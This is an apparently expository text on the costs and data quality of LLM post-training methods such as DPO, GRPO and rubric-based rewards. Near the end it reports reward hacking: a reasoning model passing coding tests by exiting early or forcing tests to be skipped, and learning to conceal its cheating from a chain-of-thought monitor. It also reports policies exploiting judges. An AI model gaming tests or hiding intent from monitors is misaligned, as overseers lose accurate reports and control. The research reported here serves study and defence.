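The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores to compute gradients. They take more memory when a batch contains more answers or longer ones. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO needs less memory per update than GRPO because it trains on two answers to a prompt rather than a whole group. GRPO software can process a group in smaller parts, which saves memory but takes longer.

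The table also leaves out the copy of the policy that generates answers in online training. This copy takes another 16 GB, and each answer in progress needs more memory for a cache of its earlier tokens. Offline DPO needs neither, so in practice GRPO uses more memory than DPO even where the table lists 144 GB for both.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on 80 GB GPUs, using one for each offline run and two for each online run. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA because full training was not feasible on this hardware. That limit fits the rule, under which the policy alone would take 112 GB.

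With LoRA, only the small set of added weights needs gradients and optimizer averages, so an 8-billion-parameter policy needs little more memory than the 16 GB its frozen weights occupy. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that QLoRA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 GB, where full training would need 1,040 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The QLoRA experiments didn't establish that the results match full training at that size.

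### Generating answers

For the largest InstructGPT model in 2022, PPO took about 12 times as much computing as imitation training, but less than 2% as much as pretraining GPT-3. Türkoğlu gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days for imitation training and 60 for PPO, including the updates on pretraining text. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

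Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has since grown. Lambert's RLHF Book reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning would cost $294,000, less than a small contract for human preference data.

Reading or generating a token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, and computing the gradients takes another 4. For each token of an answer, DPO uses 6 operations per parameter to train the policy and 2 to run the reference model, so a pair of answers takes 16 for each token of answer length. GRPO also has to generate the answers, which raises the total to 10 per token for one answer and 80 for a group of eight. Per prompt, GRPO therefore needs roughly five times as much computing as DPO.

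PPO with four models of equal size uses about 20 operations per parameter for each token. The critic accounts for 8 of these, because it predicts rewards before the update and then trains on them. Training the policy takes 6, and generation, the reference model and the reward model take 2 each. A reward model that only processes the answer therefore accounts for about a tenth of the computing.

Generation takes a larger share of the training time than of the arithmetic operations. A model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but it has to write a new answer one token at a time. Each step requires reading the model's weights from memory again, so the GPU may spend much of its time moving data. The cache of earlier tokens also grows as the answer gets longer. According to NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision*, this cache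 and the attention computation that uses it often dominate generation time.

Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generating answers, or 16 for generation when they combined maths with general instructions. These figures only partly show how computing is split between training and generation, because they don't include how long each group of GPUs was busy. The split will also be different for models that write much longer answers.

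Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 can speed up generation. In NVIDIA's own tests, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model generated about 48% faster when the cache and attention used 8 bits as well as the main layers. The whole run speeds up less because generation is only part of it. With the same gain in generation speed, a run that spends 70% of its time on generation becomes about 29% faster, and one that spends 40% becomes about 15% faster.

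In a separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 8-bit numbers only for generation reduced accuracy on a maths test from 61.6% to 58.6%. Using them for both generation and training gave 61.3% and made GRPO more than 15% faster. NVIDIA sells the GPUs and develops the software, so independent measurements would be more convincing.

Developers can also update the generating copy of the policy less often. In fully online training, each batch of answers has to wait for the latest update. Suppose generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, on separate GPUs. Each step then takes 100 seconds, and each set of GPUs is idle while the other works. If the generating copy uses slightly older weights, the two jobs can overlap and a step takes as little as 60 seconds.

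Lanchantin and colleagues tried this with DPO, refreshing the generating copy every 5, 10 or 100 updates, and got results close to those of fully online training. They expect longer intervals to save more time, with the amount depending on how well the software runs the two jobs in parallel.

Smaller groups require fewer generated answers. One pass over DeepSeekMath's 144,000 questions with 64 answers each produces 9.2 million answers, while groups of eight would need 1.2 million. Lanchantin and colleagues found no further improvement from groups larger than eight in their maths experiments, and some researchers have found that two answers can be enough. Online DPO often generates more answers than the two it trains on, so it may not reduce generation.

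Some of the generated text produces no update. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped roughly half of the maths problems in each batch because the answers to each problem were all correct or all wrong. At that rate, each useful problem requires generating about twice as many answers as the group size. Filtering out problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy would avoid some of this extra generation.

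### Scoring answers

Online training needs a judge to score every answer. A run that makes five passes over 12,500 prompts, with eight answers per prompt in each pass, needs 500,000 scores. Offline DPO on the same prompts needs 12,500 comparisons, one for each prompt's pair of answers, and can reuse them in every pass.

The table shows what this example would cost. The price of a language model's judgement, 0.1 to 1 cent, comes from *Balancing the Budget*. The cost of testing computer code is based on an assumed price of 5 cents an hour for one processor core.

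| How answers are judged | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People compare one pair per prompt, at $1 to $10 | 12,500 | $12,500 to $125,000 |
| A language model compares one pair per prompt | 12,500 | $12.50 to $125 |
| A language model grades every new answer | 500,000 | $500 to $5,000 |
| A language model checks ten criteria per answer in separate calls | 5,000,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 |
| A program runs tests for 10 seconds per answer | 500,000 | About $70 |
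| A program runs tests for 5 minutes per answer | 500,000 | About $2,100 |

Having people score all 500,000 answers would cost at least $500,000 at these prices. RLHF's reward model therefore saves money on human judgement, though it adds to the computing bill. DPO avoids that added expense only because it doesn't score new answers.

Rubrics can make an LLM judge expensive. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, so checking each one separately takes about ten calls per answer. Putting all the criteria in one call costs less, but the judge then has to assess them all at once. The prices in the table assume short judgements, so long answers or long explanations from the judge would cost more.

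The type of judge affects computing as much as the number of calls does. Unlike a reward model, a judge that reasons before scoring must generate text. If it writes 2,000 tokens to grade a 1,000-token answer, it generates twice as much text as the policy. This helps explain why the reasoning judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* took as many GPU nodes as training the policy did. Judges like these can be the part of training that uses the most computing.

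The programs that check answers also differ in how much computing they need. Comparing a final maths answer with a known one takes almost none, even when the program has to treat 2/4 and 0.5 as equal. Code has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or harmful code can't damage anything else. If testing each answer takes 10 seconds, the 500,000 answers in the example take about 1,400 core-hours, or 14 hours on 100 cores. If each takes five minutes, they take more than 17 days on the same cores.

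GPUs left idle while tests run can cost more than the cores running the tests. At 5 cents an hour each, 100 cores cost $5 an hour, while 40 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each cost $80 an hour. Renting more cores to shorten the wait is therefore usually worthwhile. Because of this idle time, a slow test suite can cost more than an LLM judge that answers quickly.

### Engineering and tuning

Offline DPO is the simplest of these methods to run because it is ordinary training on a fixed dataset. Online methods usually need one program to generate answers and another to train on them. NVIDIA explains that the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights, and that 8-bit numbers increase the difference. The developer has to measure this mismatch and correct for it by reweighting tokens in the loss. Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers also requires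 adjusting their scale after every update, which takes 2% to 3% of each step's time.

Online DPO needs careful tuning. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training often diverged suddenly. Increasing a small constant in the optimizer made this less common but slowed learning. On maths, keeping the reference model fixed made very short answers and a drop in performance more likely. On general instructions, training was too unstable when the copy of the model that generates answers was refreshed only every 100 updates. GRPO also needed adjustment because it was less stable with its original division by answer length.

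Bugs can waste resources because they may look like good results. Li found that a random-seed bug in widely used training software had made repeated offline runs identical, hiding the normal variation between them. After the fix, accuracy for one model size varied by about two percentage points between DPO runs. Without repeated runs, a developer could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

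Repeated runs take far more computing in large projects than in small ones. Li's roughly 240 runs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, took about 235 GPU-hours in total. The RLHF Book reports that a single experimental run in a large reinforcement learning project can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000 to $200,000 at $2 an hour. Offline DPO can reuse its pairs in every trial, whereas each online trial has to generate and score new answers. Ten trials of the example above would need 5 million scores, which could cost up to $50,000 in judge calls.

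## How clean the preference pairs must be

Offline DPO reuses the same preference pairs in every run, so any faults in them recur. A pair can be faulty in several ways. The labeler may misread an answer or click the wrong button. The two answers may be so close in quality that the label is nearly random. Labelers may want different things from an answer, in which case a single label records one person's taste. They may favour the longer or more polished answer even when it is less accurate. Or both answers may be poor, which makes the chosen one a bad example even though the label is right.

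Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a preference for longer responses shared by many labelers doesn't, because it pushes all the affected labels in the same direction.

### How often labelers agree

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time in 2022. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites a similar figure of 76% for an earlier summarisation dataset. Agreement is lower on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own annotators 63% of the time. Fifty people Wu recruited matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

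These rates give a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. If every pair has a right answer and two labelers make mistakes independently at the same rate *e*, they agree with probability (1−*e*)² + *e*². Agreement of 73% then means 16% of labels are wrong, 63% means 25%, and 56.1% means 33%. But many pairs have no single right answer. Wu cites earlier work in which more than 30% of examples had conflicting preferences for systematic reasons, such as differences in what people value.

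*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five public DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes. If it ranked 85% of pairs correctly and its mistakes were unrelated to the labelers', 75% agreement would mean that about 14% of the labels were wrong.

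Asking labelers to explain their choices doesn't reliably catch errors. In Wu's experiment, people picked the better of two answers and then justified the choice on a separate page. In 200 trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

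### What wrong labels do to the loss

Suppose people truly prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, and a share *f* of the labels is flipped at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$p'=(1-f)\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If 20% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 90% looks like 74%, and its log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), fall from 2.20 to 1.05. A weaker preference of 60% looks like 56%, and its log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.24. No preference can look stronger than 80% at this flip rate. The better answer still wins most of the labels as long as fewer than half are flipped.

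This affects both reward models and DPO. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds are the difference between two rewards, so a reward model learns a difference of 1.05 instead of 2.20. In DPO, the log-odds are beta times the gap between the two log-ratios, so with beta at 0.1, the gap that fits the labels falls from 22 to 10.5. Lowering beta can partly compensate in both methods, but strong preferences shrink by a larger proportion than weak ones, so no single value of beta restores them all.

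A wrong label can also have more influence than a right one. DPO weights each pair by the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the opposite of the label. If the policy already ranks two answers correctly with a margin of 0.5, a correct label gets a weight of 0.38 and a flipped label gets 0.62. If 20% of such pairs have flipped labels, they supply 29% of the total gradient weight. When the margin reaches 1.39, which corresponds to the 80% ceiling, the gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel.

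Reward-model training uses the same weighting, so if the reward model scores the better answer 0.5 higher, a correct label also gets a weight of 0.38 and a flipped one 0.62. But a wrong label changes the policy directly in DPO, whereas in RLHF it affects the policy only through the reward model.

### Experiments with flipped labels

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compared DPO with PPO plus a reward model on the same data. The experiment trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. With clean labels, both methods reached an average reward of 0.99. With flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88 and PPO reached 0.78. The reward model gave no protection here, though this is one small model on an easy task, and DPO's score dipped to 0.72 partway through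 training.

Other experiments on DPO found very different losses:

- On Plasma Plan, a planning dataset, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that DPO beat the PaLM 2-L model 83.0% of the time with 10% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%.
- *ROPO* (2024) reports that flipping 20% of labels cut DPO's win rate by 14.4%.
- In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of labels reduced the share of pairs that DPO ranked correctly from 63.6% to 55.2%. Since guessing gives 50%, DPO lost about three-fifths of what it had learned.

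The share of accuracy that reward models keep after training on flipped labels can make the damage look smaller than it is. Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets with 30% of the labels flipped. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, but guessing alone would get 50% of the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it leaves 55%, only five points above chance, and keeping 95% leaves 66.5%.

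Accuracy also misses part of the damage, because it measures only which answer scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that flipping more labels moved the models' predictions towards 50%. Wu measured the same effect in two reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% flipped labels for the model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for the one with 2 billion. The smaller model's result is close to the calculation above, in which flipping 16% of labels cut the log-odds of a 90% preference from 2.20 to about 1.2.

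Wu then had the noisy reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored their picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, but every noisy model still gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. The models trained on more flipped labels also relied more on answer length.

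*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on graded labels, which record how much better one answer is than the other. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the labels were random. Randomising half of a set of ordinary two-way labels would flip about a quarter of them. Accuracy fell least on safety judgements, probably because the differences between those answers are clearer.

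Which pairs are mislabeled can matter more than how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the largest score differences, most of the signal remained, but reversing the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. This is surprising because a reversed label on a pair with a large difference contradicts the model most strongly and so gets the largest gradient weight. The weights alone therefore don't show which errors do the most harm. People are also most likely to mislabel close pairs, so experiments with random flips may understate the damage in real datasets.

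These experiments give little reason to think that reward models tolerate label errors better than DPO does. There is better support for the broader claim that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to data quality. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found this, and also found that DPO's performance dropped more when the answers in the dataset were unlike the model's own. A likely reason is that PPO trains on the policy's own answers instead of those in the pairs.

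### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Developers can change the loss to allow for an estimated flip rate *f*. Label smoothing, called conservative DPO or cDPO, treats each label as probably right but possibly wrong. If *L*(*w*, *l*) is the DPO loss for the recorded label and *L*(*l*, *w*) is the loss for the reverse label, the smoothed loss is

$$(1-f)\,L(w,l)+f\,L(l,w)$$

Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

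$$\frac{(1-f)\,L(w,l)-f\,L(l,w)}{1-2f}$$

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Smoothing lowers each pair's gradient weight by *f*, and robust DPO raises it by *f*/(1−2*f*). The table shows the effect when 20% of labels are flipped, the developer sets *f* to 20%, and the policy ranks the answers correctly with a margin of 0.5. The net push is the average push in the right direction after subtracting the push from flipped labels.

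| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.38 | – | 0.38 |
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| cDPO | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| rDPO | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.38 |

Smoothing limits the policy's confidence but doesn't recover the true preference. Training stops raising the policy's confidence in a recorded label at 80%, and lowers it if it goes higher. Robust DPO restores the full update on average, but it also makes the update from each flipped label larger. In a simplified setting, Chowdhury and colleagues show that when a fraction *f* of labels is flipped, robust DPO needs about 1/(1−2*f*)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean data. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many at 40%.

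In their film-review experiment with 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO reached 0.99, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. The same corrections also work on the reward-model loss, where smoothing raised PPO's result from 0.78 to 0.87 and the robust loss raised it to 0.94. On Plasma Plan, a version of cDPO that used graded labels scored about ten points lower than DPO at every flip rate.

Later papers are less favourable to robust DPO. *ROPO* reports that neither cDPO nor rDPO reliably reduced the effect of noise. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that both declined more slowly than DPO on a safety dataset but still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. Newer methods try to identify individual bad labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and did better than ROPO at every flip rate from 5% to 30% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each of these papers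 ranks its own method first, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

Most of these tests flip labels at random, which suits losses that assume random errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also flipped labels according to length, so that shorter answers appeared better. When it flipped 20% or more of the labels this way, Dr. DPO, the robust loss from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, did worse than plain DPO. A consistent error looks like a real preference, so a loss that uses only the labels can't reliably distinguish the two.

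### Relabelling and selecting pairs

Developers can correct the data instead of changing the loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength made a reward model worse, and that flipping their labels improved it. The model fitted the pairs with the strongest preferences almost perfectly, but it did so by learning surface patterns.

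The same correction works for DPO. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every label that a reward model contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. In both cases, DPO improved the model more with the new labels than with the original ones. Some of the flipped labels were probably right, but the corrections outweighed the new errors. Relabelling this way may also remove minority preferences from the data.

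Djuhera and colleagues built a dataset, UltraMix, from the five they had checked. They kept pairs that had well-written prompts and labels that matched the reward model's scores, removed duplicates and favoured pairs whose chosen answers scored highly. This first version had 170,000 pairs. On average over 14 benchmarks, it did slightly better than TuluDPO, the best of the five, but it did worse on coding and instruction following because the filters had removed too many useful examples of those tasks.

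The team then added 17,000 maths and coding pairs and 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning, for which it accepted slightly weaker prompts. The final UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. It raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 53.96 to 56.04 and of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 59.56 to 62.05. Six other models also improved. For Llama, filtering alone accounted for only 0.2 of the 2.1 points, and the rest came after the team restored the balance of tasks.

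A developer who chooses DPO to avoid a reward model may therefore still need one to clean the pairs.

Developers can also choose pairs before paying for labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* recommends generating many answers to each prompt and labelling only the most informative comparisons. Its criterion combines how much each change in the policy's parameters would affect the policy with how much the chosen comparisons reveal about that change. The paper proves upper and lower limits on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best one. Both limits are proportional to the criterion divided by the number of labels, so halving the criterion helps about as much as doubling the labels.

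In simulations, this method needed fewer labels than random selection, while choosing the answers that the reference model was most likely to write and comparing those worked poorly. In experiments on language models, the method also beat arbitrary selection on film reviews with 175 labels and on HH-RLHF with half of the 160,800 available pairs. These experiments did not compare it with other careful ways of choosing pairs.

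### Good answers or a clear difference

A correct label doesn't make a pair useful if both answers are poor. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. In their experiments, improving the chosen answers consistently improved DPO's results, even when the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers stayed the same. Varying the rejected answers while keeping the chosen ones fixed had little effect.

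*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports an apparent exception. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model was trained on pairs in which a weak model wrote the chosen answer and an even weaker model wrote the rejected one. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers, the Tulu model scored 0.4 points higher on average than with Tulu 3's own preference data, whose chosen answers were much better. Chosen answers from a small Llama model raised the Tulu model's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points, although the Llama model was worse at GSM8K than the Tulu model.

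Pan and colleagues' own formula helps explain how this can happen. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, while 30% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones are correct. Correct answers are then three times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and wrong answers are 0.78 times as common. With beta at 1, the resulting policy is correct 79% of the time, far more often than the chosen answers. Weak pairs can therefore improve a model if the chosen answers are better on average than the rejected ones. When a developer can't be sure of that, good chosen answers are safer.

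Researchers also disagree about how much the two answers in a pair should differ. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes one group of methods that maximises the gap in quality and another that uses pairs with minimal differences. Large gaps make wrong labels less likely, but they may teach the model only obvious distinctions. Very similar answers are harder to label, and training on them can make the model less likely to produce the chosen answers. For reward models with at least a billion parameters, Shen and colleagues found little difference between training on pairs with dissimilar answers and training on a random sample of the same size.

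### Labels from models and programs

A language model can label every pair by the same written standard without tiring. This removes differences between individual labelers, but any bias in the model then affects the whole dataset, and adding more labels from the same model doesn't average it out.

Software bugs can also affect a large share of the labels at once. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, and a scoring bug went unnoticed for months after the dataset was released. Wu reports that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

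Wu also tested how firmly 15 language models held to their choices. Each model chose between two answers, and the experimenter then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim 4% to 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was visible and 52% of the time when only its choice was visible. When the experimenter instead stated the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Models were most easily swayed on close pairs. These results suggest that a follow-up question is a poor way to check AI labels. They don't measure the labels' error rate, because developers normally record a model's first choice without arguing.

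For tasks with checkable answers, a developer can pair a correct answer with a wrong one, so the label doesn't depend on taste. The checking program can still make mistakes. The coding dataset that Djuhera and colleagues examined had fewer pairs in the wrong order than the other four, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot. Training on it gave the best coding scores of the five original datasets, but raised the Llama model's overall average by less than 0.1 points, compared with 3.9 for TuluDPO.

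Two answers in a correctly labelled pair can also differ in ways the label doesn't capture. The chosen answer may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, or it may be shorter. If correct answers in the dataset tend to be shorter, the policy may learn to be brief as well as correct. In some of the coding pairs, both programs did the same thing and the chosen one only had more comments.

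## Which tasks can be scored: programs and written rubrics

GRPO's formula is the same wherever the scores come from, so it can work on tasks a program can't check if something else can score the answers well enough to train on. The belief that it works only on tasks a program can check probably comes from its best-known results, in which programs marked answers to maths and coding problems.

### What a program can check

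In the simplest case, a program compares the policy's final answer with a known one. The prompt includes an instruction to put the answer in a fixed place, such as a box at the end. The program reads the answer, rewrites it in a standard form, and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to questions about images, with programs that compare times, lists, points and the boxes drawn around objects. It also turns some multiple-choice questions into open ones, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

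Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its language. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted. Programs can also check whether a response follows instructions about form, such as a word limit or a required number of paragraphs. *Tulu 3* trained on such instructions as well as on maths.

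These programs check different amounts of an answer. Lean checks the whole proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the intended question. Unit tests check code only on the inputs they contain. Matching the final answer ignores the reasoning, so a solution scores 1 even if it contains two mistakes that cancel out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that grade individual reasoning steps to catch such cases.

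DeepSeek used programs to compute the rewards for R1-Zero, an experimental model it described alongside DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. For the correctness reward, a program compared maths answers with known ones and ran code on test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with no imitation stage. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem, and to 86.7% when the developers took the most common of 64 answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the answers are unusually easy to mark by program and hard to guess.

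DeepSeek's researchers avoided a neural reward model for R1-Zero because they had found that the policy might exploit one during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining it would have taken more computing and complicated the process. But R1-Zero's rewards didn't measure readability, and its reasoning was often hard to follow and mixed several languages. The later stages of DeepSeek-R1's training used reward models for general requests as well as scoring by programs.

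### When the program is wrong

Checkers can reject correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025) found that rule-based programs for marking maths recognised only about 86% of correct answers on average. Most of the answers they missed were in a form the rules didn't cover. For example, a program might accept 2√2 but reject the equivalent √8.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers, four of them correct, and the program accepts only three, all correct. Those three have an advantage of +1.29 and the other five have −0.77, so GRPO makes the fourth correct answer less likely, just as it does the wrong ones. Over many groups, such errors do less harm than this example suggests. If the program rejects a share *a* of correct answers and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones, correct answers score 1 − *a* − *b* higher on average than wrong ones. With *a* at 14% and *b* at zero,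 the difference is still 0.86.

The policy can, however, learn from errors that depend on how it writes its answers. If the program accepts only 2√2, the policy will learn to simplify its answers, which does little harm. An error in the stored answer is worse, because no correct solution can score and training reinforces any wrong answer that matches.

Unit tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. In 2023, researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of about 80. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that the original tests had accepted was wrong. In 2024, OpenAI asked software developers to review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in public software projects. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the problems because the tests might reject valid solutions. HumanEval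 and SWE-bench are used to evaluate models, but AI developers also train models on tests of the same kind.

A policy can also pass tests without solving the problem. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that one of the company's reasoning models learned two ways to do this while training on coding tasks. In the first, its code exited before all the tests had run, and a flaw in the set-up counted this as success. In the second, its code raised an error that made the test software skip the tests. Both tricks became common during training.

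Fixing the test environment removes a trick once someone has found it. To find more tricks, OpenAI had a second language model read the policy's reasoning. This monitor caught 95% of the cheating in one set of tasks, compared with 60% when it saw only the policy's actions. But when the researchers penalised the policy for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the policy learned to cheat without writing down its intention. Developers can use such a monitor to find faulty tests, but training the policy against the monitor makes it less useful.

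### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric extends scoring to answers that no program can mark as a whole. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt a list of criteria and had an LLM judge decide whether an answer met each one. If criterion *j* has weight *w_j*, and *c_j* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

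A checkable reward is the simplest case of a rubric reward. The rubric has one criterion, such as "the final answer is 42", and a program rather than a judge checks it, so the formula gives 1 or 0.

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total need of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The table uses four of the rubric's seven criteria, with the weights the team assigned to each category in training. Answer A calculates the total correctly and recommends giving all of it at once. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but skips the calculation.

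| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the total need | 1.0 (essential) | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 (essential) | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 (important) | Not met | Met |
| Says that the blood values show severe acidosis | 0.3 (optional) | Met | Not met |
| Reward | 3.0 in total | 1.3/3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 |

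The safer answer scores higher, but the dangerous one still earns 0.43. If the group's average were 0.3, GRPO would make both more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give each answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt, on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and other OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers.

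The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on simple ratings without a rubric. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues first reported a gain of up to 28%, measured on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%.

Part of the HealthBench gain comes from giving the judge better information. In a separate comparison, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

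| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gain from the best rubric. Rubrics from a model with access to reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics, which matters because expert rubrics are expensive. The weights mattered less than you might expect. In another test, removing the category labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Using the same general criteria for every prompt also did worse than writing a rubric for each one.

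In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and in the final test, so a policy that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well on both. The GPQA result doesn't have this problem, because the scoring program mostly just reads the letter of the chosen answer.

Gunjal and colleagues didn't test tasks that involve tools, but DR Tulu (2025) provides some evidence on them. It is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long research reports, which no program could check as a whole. Its developers trained it with rubrics that they updated during training, using the model's new answers and the pages it had found. They report that it clearly beat earlier open models on four benchmarks and matched or beat some commercial research systems. However, these benchmarks also relied heavily on rubric-based marking.

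### How a policy exploits its judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested whether a rising rubric score means better answers. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Within each subject, both judges were used with the same rubrics, GRPO settings and training prompts, of which there were 12,519 in medicine and 19,806 in science. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, then judged the model's answers on the same rubrics.

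Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science ones. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in each field. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were wrong acceptances. In medicine it wrongly accepted 10.3% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, and in science it wrongly accepted 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

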